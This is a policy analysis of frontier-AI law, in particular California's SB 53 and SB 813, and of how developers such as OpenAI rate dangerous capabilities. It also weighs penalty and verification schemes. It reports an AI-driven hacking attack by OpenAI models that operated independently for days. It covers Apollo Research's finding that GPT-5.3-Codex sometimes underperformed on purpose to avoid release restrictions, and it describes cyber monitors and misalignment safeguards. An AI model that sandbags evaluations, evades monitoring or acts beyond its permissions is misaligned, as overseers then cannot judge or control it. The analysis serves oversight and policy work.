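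No one knows how often an auditor would catch a false statement, but there are reasons to expect it would be less than half the time. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audits as compliance audits, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass even if its model remained dangerous. A developer may also release several models between annual audits.

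Auditors also depend on their clients. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who has written legislation on AI auditors, warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest. The research on company accounts partly supports this concern, since companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services were less likely to report weaknesses in their controls.

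California regulates AI auditors but does not require audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Auditors who check compliance with state AI laws will have to register, may not review their own earlier work, and may not take an audit if a financial interest would likely impair their objectivity. An audit can help reduce a developer's liability, which gives honest developers a reason to buy one. But auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years. Like a securities firm's recorded phone calls, those files could later become evidence against the client, so the reduction in liability has to be large enough to outweigh that risk.

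### Enforcement and pre-emption by late 2026

By late 2026, there was no widely reported case of a developer paying a penalty under SB 53. The OpenAI suit brings claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so the suit could still involve SB 53.

OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53. The July 2025 draft made a loss of control reportable if it caused death, injury, or financial or property damage, but the final law covers only death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring is also reportable, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that Newsom asked experts in a September executive order how to bring incidents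 like the Hugging Face attack within the law's definition of a reportable incident.

Official guidance has been slow to arrive. As of February 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had published only interim contact details for incident reports. Its first annual summary of incidents, which it must publish by January 2027, should give the first sign of how much developers are reporting. Few reports could mean few incidents, a narrow definition of an incident, or companies failing to report, so the total will be as hard to interpret as the number of weaknesses companies disclose in their financial controls.

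In November the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* treats SB 53 more as a source of evidence for later laws than as a complete system of control. It calls for California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also considers how detailed developers' frameworks should be. This affects penalties, because it is easier to prove that a developer broke a specific promise than a vague one. SB 53 lost its compulsory audits before it passed, so verification depends for now on whistleblowers, investigators and whatever outside testing developers choose to buy.

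Eight days later, Newsom published recommendations that would change this. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that they include minimum state standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power to shut models down in an emergency. The commentator Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan, adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to prove their own compliance, and that a court could stop any that failed to do so from developing further models. For a developer losing $1 million a day, a month's halt would cost 30 times SB 53's maximum penalty. The halt would also apply to a developer that hadn't tested enough to prove its compliance. None of this is law yet, and Newsom is about to leave office, though his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

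Federal law could override all three state acts. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to pass a law that does, but he expects developers to challenge any stronger California rules in court. No federal law yet requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. If one does, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal reporting in place of its own, provided the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rule would also violate SB 53.

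## How AI developers classify their own models

The leading AI developers were already writing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, and they chose their own danger thresholds and tests. A framework lists levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the developer promises to apply once a model reaches each level. Anthropic numbers its AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and the more serious "Critical", and applies them separately to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

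The developer also decides whether a model has reached a level. At OpenAI, the company's leaders and a committee called the Safety Advisory Group review the evidence. After OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time, the Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, credited the company with disclosing facts against its own interest, but objected that it had set the threshold, designed the scale and made the assessment. The arrangement is like the two-box form in the first example, except that the developer also wrote the form and decided how much work ticking "dangerous" creates.

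### Ratings without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in earlier models. It said it could no longer clearly do so for Claude Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model had the capability.

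Two months later, OpenAI gave a High biology rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence that its product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, explains how OpenAI reached this rating. A High model removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important security flaws. OpenAI tested for this with professional hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. It considers passing all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, partly because the simulated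 networks have no defenders.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It succeeded in 12 of the 15 simulated-network scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models did equally well on the puzzles, and the score on web applications rose only from 87% to 90%.

Results from an outside security firm, Irregular, were less alarming. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. On three other groups of challenges it did no better than GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older model that OpenAI hadn't rated High, although Irregular ran the two models with different software. OpenAI couldn't be certain that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capabilities but couldn't rule them out, so it rated the model High as a precaution.

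### What the ratings cost

ASL-3 committed Anthropic to filtering out answers that could help with such weapons and to guarding the model more closely against theft. Filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI built a two-stage monitor, in which a fast program picks out conversations on sensitive topics and a slower one judges whether they are dangerous. OpenAI reused this design for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the cyber rating probably cost it less than the biology rating had.

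The cyber rating also delayed some sales. Paying ChatGPT users got GPT-5.3-Codex immediately, but Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that OpenAI held back full access for companies that wanted to build the model into their own software. It reserved the most sensitive security work for professionals it had vetted.

Most customers would hardly have noticed the other safeguards. OpenAI sends suspicious requests to a less capable model and expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic, according to its *Cyber Safety* page. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor, which would cost about $700,000 at $200 an hour. The safeguards also burden some honest users. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, only 24% of the model's responses that the monitor flagged were harmful or high-risk. OpenAI accepts these false alarms to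 catch more dangerous cases.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of breaking the law, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for models with a High cyber rating. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

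OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a High cyber rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and objected that OpenAI hadn't changed it before the release.

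OpenAI had weak support for its claim about autonomy. It had no robust test for autonomy and no settled threshold, so it relied on its own experts' judgment and on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. Some evidence in the system card counts against the claim. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that the model's cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Without a settled threshold, this evidence doesn't prove that the model had enough autonomy to need the safeguards.

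OpenAI assumed that the cyber capability was present because it couldn't rule it out, but that long-range autonomy was absent because its tests hadn't demonstrated it. It would have needed the misalignment safeguards if it had applied the cautious standard to both conditions.

The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. By mid-November 2026 there was no publicly reported penalty or ruling over the release.

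### How a cautious rating creates legal risk

The Midas Project's complaint depended on the High rating, because OpenAI's framework wouldn't have required the misalignment safeguards if the model had been rated lower. OpenAI could have defended a lower rating by citing Irregular's results and the limits of its own tests. A critic might have called that rating unreasonable, since the model had passed all three tests, but it is harder to prove that a judgment was unreasonable than that a promised safeguard was missing.

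Suppose that a High rating requires $5 million of safeguards for the public release and another $15 million against misalignment. The attorney general has an even chance of proving that a promised safeguard was missing, and a one-in-ten chance of proving that a low rating was unreasonable. With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the developer's choices cost:

| Developer's choice | Safeguards | Expected penalty | Total |
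| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rates the model below High | $0 | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Rates it High, adds only the release safeguards | $5 million | $0.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Rates it High, adds all the safeguards | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |

The developer that adds half the promised safeguards faces a larger expected penalty than the one that adds none. Raising the maximum penalty above $30 million would persuade a developer that had already chosen the High rating to add all the safeguards. But a developer that hadn't yet chosen a rating would still do best by choosing the low one until the maximum reached $200 million.

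SB 53 probably had little influence on OpenAI's choice in February because its penalty is so low. A High rating may matter more in lawsuits like the one over the Hugging Face attack, because a plaintiff can use it as evidence of what the developer knew, even if the developer chose the rating out of caution. OpenAI had rated one of the two models involved in that attack High for cybersecurity.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its legal duties in California and the EU. It describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If California accepts this division, OpenAI may no longer owe a penalty under SB 53 for breaking promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework. A penalty for broken promises gives developers a reason to separate their legal commitments from their other promises, but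 OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as the EU's code of practice for large AI models, which also expects developers to write a framework.

### From High to Critical

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried out the Hugging Face attack, critics began to argue that the company's ratings were too low. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) reported that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical by independently finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

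Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition covered the attack. But he acknowledged that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack might not have involved the most severe ones. OpenAI didn't answer questions about the rating while it reviewed the incident. Returning to the February dispute, Johnston said OpenAI could no longer easily argue that its High-rated models lacked long-range autonomy, because they had reportedly operated independently for days. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

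OpenAI moved towards a Critical rating in steps. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might have reached it, and treated this as separate from the Hugging Face attack. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed the model met the threshold. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The rating doesn't settle whether the models in the July attack were Critical at the time.

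A Critical rating burdens OpenAI much more than a High one. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, including work on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also reports stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

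The reporting threshold from the first example suggests why a developer might be slower to apply the more expensive rating. Suppose that a missed danger has a one-half chance of being discovered, and that discovery would cost the developer $400 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If a High rating costs $2 million, the developer applies it when the chance of danger is above 1%. If a Critical rating means a 60-day halt at $1 million a day, the developer waits until the chance is above 30%. Once the developer has built the safeguards and the halt is over, the formal rating adds little cost, and the threshold falls.

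OpenAI's behavior fits this pattern. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because it couldn't rule out the danger, but didn't rate Astra Critical until it believed the model met the definition. By then it had strengthened its safeguards and was ready to release the model. The pattern also has a more innocent explanation, since good tests take weeks and OpenAI was tightening its controls while it ran them. Six weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the attack and the rating, which isn't long for such an assessment.

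### Late, missing and weak tests

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times during the year. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it will place every new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no such tiers in the safety reports for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied.

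OpenAI either assessed the risk of losing control and failed to report the result, or under-tested by not assessing that risk. Outsiders can't tell which, and neither would be reassuring, because the Hugging Face attack was a loss of control.

Cases at other developers mostly concern late publication. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on it about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. The *Financial Times* provided better evidence of weaker testing that April, when it reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers to examine new models from months to days. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient.

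Developers may also lack a good test for a danger. Under OpenAI's reading of its framework, a model with a High cyber rating needs misalignment safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy. Without a reliable test for autonomy, OpenAI was less likely to find it and so less likely to have to pay for the safeguards. OpenAI therefore had the same incentive as the developer in the earlier example, which saved $2 million by choosing a test that couldn't find anything. OpenAI said it was working on better tests.

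A developer could also test honestly and still underestimate what its model can do, because the model may underperform on purpose. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex for deceptive behavior and found that it sometimes did this when answering questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its release.

Some of OpenAI's choices make a high rating more likely. For example, it counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusing doesn't make a model look incapable. None of the public cases shows that a developer skipped a test to avoid a higher rating. A rush to release a model before a competitor would explain most of them equally well.

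### Why developers rate models as dangerous

SB 53 can't explain why developers began giving precautionary ratings, because the ratings for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent came before it. OpenAI was already preparing for a High biology rating in June 2025. Before SB 53 took effect, OpenAI also rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding model, below High in cybersecurity but predicted in its safety report that other models would soon cross the threshold. Fear of ordinary lawsuits could have played a part from the beginning, since tort law is much older than these ratings.

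The simplest explanation is that the tests were inconclusive. OpenAI's three cyber tests could show that a model lacked an important skill, but passing them didn't prove that it could carry out a major attack. A developer that took the danger seriously would choose the higher rating regardless of the law. The wording of the Astra rating supports this explanation, because OpenAI dropped "cannot rule out" once it had stronger evidence.

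The High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex was probably easier to apply because it cost OpenAI little, slowing some sales but leaving most customers unaffected. If cost were the main consideration, developers would apply a rating soon after the safeguards were ready, however long ago test results had first suggested a danger. Comparing the dates of ratings, safeguards and test results across many models would test this. OpenAI's two cyber ratings fit this explanation, but they are too few to establish a pattern.

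A danger rating may also be good advertising, because it shows customers that a model is unusually powerful. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and two days later welcomed customers to the "AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to Fortune (2026). Strict rules can benefit a company that already has the required safeguards if its rivals don't.

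Marketing doesn't explain why OpenAI accepted the restrictions that came with these ratings. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company also decided not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Marketing is an unlikely reason for that decision, but safety may not have been the only one, since OpenAI was by then under investigation in California. Dangerous capabilities can also bring government intervention. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently in part because of the model's cyber abilities. The White House had no specific legal power to block the model, but Anthropic had reason to want good relations with it.

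Reputation is the hardest explanation to test, because a developer that worries about public blame and one that worries about the danger itself would often choose the same rating. If reputation matters most, models with similar test scores should have received more cautious ratings after the Hugging Face attack than before it. If developers mainly want publicity, rated models should attract more customers than equally capable unrated ones. The most useful evidence would be developers' internal estimates of the probability of danger, written down before they chose a rating. These would show how likely a danger had to be before a developer applied the label, and whether it demanded more evidence when the safeguards were expensive. Developers don't normally publish such estimates, and after the California suit they have more reason to keep them private.

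### When every new model is High

If developers give precautionary ratings too often, the ratings become less informative, like banks' defensive filings. Something like this has happened with OpenAI's biology ratings, which no longer help outsiders tell its recent models apart. The company treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models", even though it scored below the median expert in one test of laboratory troubleshooting. The rating may still be correct for all of these models, since a new model usually keeps most of its predecessor's abilities.

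The loss is smaller than it would be for a bank that files a report on every customer. OpenAI publishes detailed test results with its ratings, so readers can still compare one model with another. It also says whether it believes a model has reached a level or only can't rule that out. Unlike a suspicious activity report, a High rating leads directly to safeguards, which can prevent harm even if nobody outside the company reads OpenAI's report.

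Over-reporting causes more problems inside the company, where the rating obliges OpenAI to monitor its users. OpenAI warns that false alarms from the cyber monitor give people and programs more conversations to review and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

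## Proposals for penalties that keep AI capability reports honest

The frontier AI laws fine developers for false or unreasonable statements, but the fines are small, and a developer that tests very little has few findings to misreport. Researchers and legislators have proposed changes, but most of these reduce one distortion and risk making another worse.

### Punishing concealment

A legislature could punish developers for hiding what they found but not for honest mistakes. Like other knowledge standards, this would remove the need for defensive reports but give developers a reason to test less and write less down. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite research suggesting that some firms keep fewer records because they fear plaintiffs will use them in court.

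In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest penalties for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting. They expect this to make developers set up internal processes for reporting accurately. Negligence is easier to prove than a lie, so the rule would catch a developer that lost an alarming test result, but it would catch one that never ran the test only if the law also defined how much testing was enough.

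Concealment is also hard to punish if the law is vague about what firms must report. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited unclear rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. Some denied that any defect existed, and one later recalled its vehicles for the problem regulators had identified. Similarly, some states didn't require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, so companies kept quiet even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

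### Safe harbours for developers that come forward

Kolt and colleagues also propose protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, as some environmental and financial rules do. This safe harbour addresses under-reporting by firms that fear the consequences of an admission. In the opening example, the $200 million cost of an admission raised the developer's reporting threshold from 5% to 10%. If half of that cost is legal and half comes from lost customers, a safe harbour can remove only the legal half, which lowers the threshold to 6.7%.

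To limit the damage to a developer's reputation, Kolt and colleagues suggest removing its name from some reports before rival developers and outside experts see them. The government would still know who sent them. They concede that readers might guess the developer from the tests it describes.

Aviation has the best-known system of this kind. American pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish them. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railway regulator copied it, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative as airlines, partly because developers compete so intensely and partly because unions help run some aviation schemes and the AI industry has almost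 none.

A safe harbour can also lower the expected penalty for misconduct, as overly generous discounts do for polluters. A developer might report its worst finding through the protected channel so that nobody could use it in court. Legislators could reduce this risk by protecting the report but not the facts in it, and by requiring the developer to fix the problem. Victims could still sue over harm they could prove without the report.

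Kolt and colleagues also suggest a deposit that developers would pay when they joined a voluntary reporting scheme and get back gradually if they took part in good faith. This would help with developers that might be unable to pay a fine later, because they would already have paid the deposit. But somebody would have to judge good faith, which is as difficult as proving concealment.

### Charging for unfounded reports

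Takáts's proposal to charge banks a fee for each report would discourage needless reports, but it would work less well for reports of dangerous capabilities. A developer that rates a model as dangerous already has to pay for safeguards and accept delays, so adding a fee would mostly make it report less.

A fee would make more sense for incident reports, which are cheaper to file and could be far more numerous. But it would discourage developers from reporting near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't), and those reports might help them prevent the next accident. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that healthcare has up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At $10,000 a report, a developer would pay $3 million to report 300 near misses.

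Wei and Heim instead stress clear definitions of what firms must report, since officials can't learn much if they receive more reports than they can read. For serious incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a short early report that the developer can amend after investigating.

### Reporting a probability

A developer that sees a 30% chance of danger could report 30% instead of choosing between "safe" and "dangerous", but it would still need a reason to give its real estimate. One solution is a squared-error penalty, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for scoring weather forecasts.

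Let r be the probability that the developer reports. Let x be 1 if the danger turns out to be real and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is

K·(r − x)²

where K is the largest possible penalty. If the developer really believes that the probability is p, it expects to pay

K·[p·(1 − r)² + (1 − p)·r²]

which simplifies to

K·(r − p)² + K·p·(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on what the developer reports. The first is zero if r equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report minimises the expected penalty. If K is $100 million and p is 30%, the developer's options are:

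| Reported probability | Penalty if the danger is real | Penalty if it isn't | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $100 million | $0 | $30 million |
| 5% | $90.25 million | $0.25 million | $27.25 million |
| 30% | $49 million | $9 million | $21 million |
| 60% | $16 million | $36 million | $30 million |
| 100% | $0 | $100 million | $70 million |

An honest developer still pays $21 million on average. The state could refund a fixed sum to every developer, which wouldn't change which report is in their financial interest. The rule also rewards testing. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 10% expects to pay $9 million, and a perfect test would reduce that to zero, so the test is worth buying if it costs $1 million.

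The incentive to report honestly weakens if a high report also triggers expensive duties. Suppose a developer must spend $20 million on safeguards if it reports 5% or more. A developer that believes 30% would pay $41 million on average if it were honest and about $27 million if it reported just under 5%. K would have to be at least $320 million to make honesty cheaper. For a developer that believes 10%, K would have to be $8 billion, because the penalty for a small misstatement is low.

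For the same reason, the rule works badly for rare dangers. If the true probability is one in 1,000, reporting zero adds only $100 to the expected penalty when K is $100 million. A developer wouldn't hire an analyst to save $100, even if the danger could cause $400 billion of damage.

A logarithmic penalty punishes overconfidence more heavily. The developer owes K times the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Reporting one in a million instead of one in 1,000 would then add about $590,000 to the expected penalty. But a developer that reported one in a million would owe $1.4 billion if the danger proved real, and it might not have that much.

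Both rules also require someone to find out whether a model is dangerous. Suppose the regulator discovers half of all real dangers and treats every other model as safe. A developer that believes there is a 30% chance its model is dangerous then does best to report 15%, the chance that the model is dangerous and the regulator discovers it. If the regulator discovers only one danger in 100, the best report is 0.3%. If the regulator penalizes developers only when it discovers a danger, the best report is 100%, whatever the developer believes.

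A regulator could avoid this by asking about something it can check, such as whether an independent laboratory could get the model to complete a particular simulated cyberattack within four weeks. If the regulator checked only one model in ten, chosen at random, and multiplied the penalty by ten, an honest report would still be cheapest for a developer that could afford the penalty. This could work for hacking skills, but no laboratory can test whether a model will help someone start a pandemic.

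### Compulsory tests and liability without knowledge

A law that specifies tests stops a developer from saving money by not finding out what its models can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for mandatory outside testing of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), he wants the tests to cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, and wants authorities to block models that fail.

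Compulsory tests need a regulator that can choose good ones and keep them up to date. If developers must also disclose the results of any other tests they run, some may stop running those extra tests, a risk Kolt and colleagues also mention.

Anthropic's proposal goes beyond a fixed list. It would give an independent evaluator access to the developer's most capable models and full risk report, and let the evaluator publish any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. The evaluator could then report a danger that nobody has tested for.

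Holding developers liable whatever they knew also removes the benefit of ignorance, but it leaves the choice of tests to the developers, who usually know their models best. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, and cites research which found that Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of unwelcome knowledge. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues note that nuclear operators who don't secure their plants well enough can be liable for harm caused by outsiders, and think AI companies should likewise remain responsible for harm when others misuse their systems.

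Under American negligence law, courts can already hold some developers liable for not testing for dangerous capabilities. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat lacked proper equipment because it had no working radio receiver, even though most tugboats didn't carry one. A court could similarly find a developer careless for omitting a cheap test that its rivals also omit. But a victim would have to show that the test was a reasonable precaution at the time, which is harder to show for a new kind of AI evaluation than for a radio.

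Holding developers liable whether or not they knew of a danger can also lead careful ones to over-report or withhold useful models. Kierans and colleagues suggest limiting liability for developers that obtain federal safety certification, as American law does for nuclear accidents. The limit would make developers less fearful but also weaken their reason to report catastrophic dangers. In the opening example, a developer worth $10 billion and facing a potential $400 billion disaster had a reporting threshold of 0.4%. If its liability stopped at $1 billion, the threshold would rise to 4%, compared with 0.005% for society. Certification would therefore have to prevent enough disasters to make up for the weaker incentive to report.

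Kierans and colleagues also argue that thorough records reduce a responsible firm's liability and make the firm easier to insure. They rely on research in which judges, lawyers and insurers discussed nuclear security. This research is a useful counterweight to the Coors brewery case, but nuclear operators work under detailed safety rules, so their records can show that they complied. An AI developer without such rules has fewer standards that its records could show it met.

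### Verifiers that developers choose

Outside verification raises the chance of detection without raising the penalty. This matters most when a developer couldn't pay a larger fine. A developer worth $100 million has a threshold of 40% if its chance of being caught is 50%. If verification raises that chance to 90%, the threshold falls to 22%. A larger fine would leave it at 40%. Verification may also find the danger before it hurts anyone.

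Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Other proposals would have the government license private verifiers and let developers choose among them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

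In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, objects to this arrangement because developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. The Institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money.

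Suppose an insurer covers $1 billion of damage and charges $10 million because it thinks the chance of a disaster is 1%. If the chance is really 5%, the insurer loses $40 million on average. A verifier that makes the same mistake might lose nothing if its clients stay. But the insurer has no reason to care about damage above $1 billion, and it has few past AI disasters to learn from. Shavell pointed out that the insurer must also be able to see how careful its clients are.

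### What became of California's SB 813

Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The Institute's essay, which uses the bill as an example, wrongly reports that it failed in the 2026 session. The essay was already online in August, before the legislature's final vote on the 30th.

The version that the essay describes did disappear. It would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation accredited by the attorney general. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that would have created a state AI commission, and names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification, as the bill's source. By July the bill's main provisions included no protection from lawsuits. The final text dropped the commission too, although GovBuddy's summary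 still mentions it.

The final law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency originally had until 2028, but according to Mondaq, an executive order moved the deadline to May 2027. Developers may pay verifiers market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though a verifier may still hope to be hired again.

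Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the companion bill, said the state can't expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But audits remain voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can still choose not to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

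### How to pay a verifier

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a formal model of private regulators that check AI companies. The government can pay these regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Or it can use what the paper calls a vigilant incentive, paying them all the time but taking the money back if they miss an unsafe company.

The model has 50 regulators and 50 companies, and each gradually copies peers that are doing better. Pairs of companies race to build a new AI system. A company can skip safety work to go faster, but this may cause a disaster. A high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one, while a low-quality regulator catches none. Being high-quality costs a regulator one unit, and the government payment is 1.2 units.

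In one version, unsafe companies work 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% chance of disaster. If both companies in a race are unsafe, they produce only 60% as much value as two safe ones. But each is tempted to skip safety, because the faster company usually wins the whole prize.

Companies soon learn to behave safely only when they face a high-quality regulator. Under the bounty, a high-quality regulator then catches no unsafe companies and loses one unit, while a low-quality one breaks even. Regulators stop investing in quality, and companies go back to being unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, the high-quality regulator keeps its payment and makes a profit of 0.2. The low-quality one loses its payment because it misses unsafe companies, so most regulators choose high quality in the cases where this makes companies safer.

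A detection rate of about 60% gave the best results in the model. At much higher rates, companies become cautious even when society would benefit from faster development, which Bova and colleagues call overregulation. In their example, skipping safety makes development four times as fast and carries a 50% risk of disaster. Regulation would then mostly slow down useful work, because skipping safety still yields twice the value of safe development after allowing for disasters.

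The model initially assumes that a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. When Bova and colleagues added harm to the public equal to 20% of society's benefit from faster AI, regulation became much more worthwhile and overregulation mattered less. So the 60% figure depends on the model's assumptions and isn't a target for real auditors. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what detection rate real regulators would achieve, or whether governments could change it.

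The vigilant incentive also needs a government that discovers what the regulators miss. If it discovers only some of these failures, a low-quality regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time. With a payment of 1.2, the government has to discover more than five in six failures to make high quality profitable. A payment of 2 would lower this to one in two, but larger payments also cause more overregulation.

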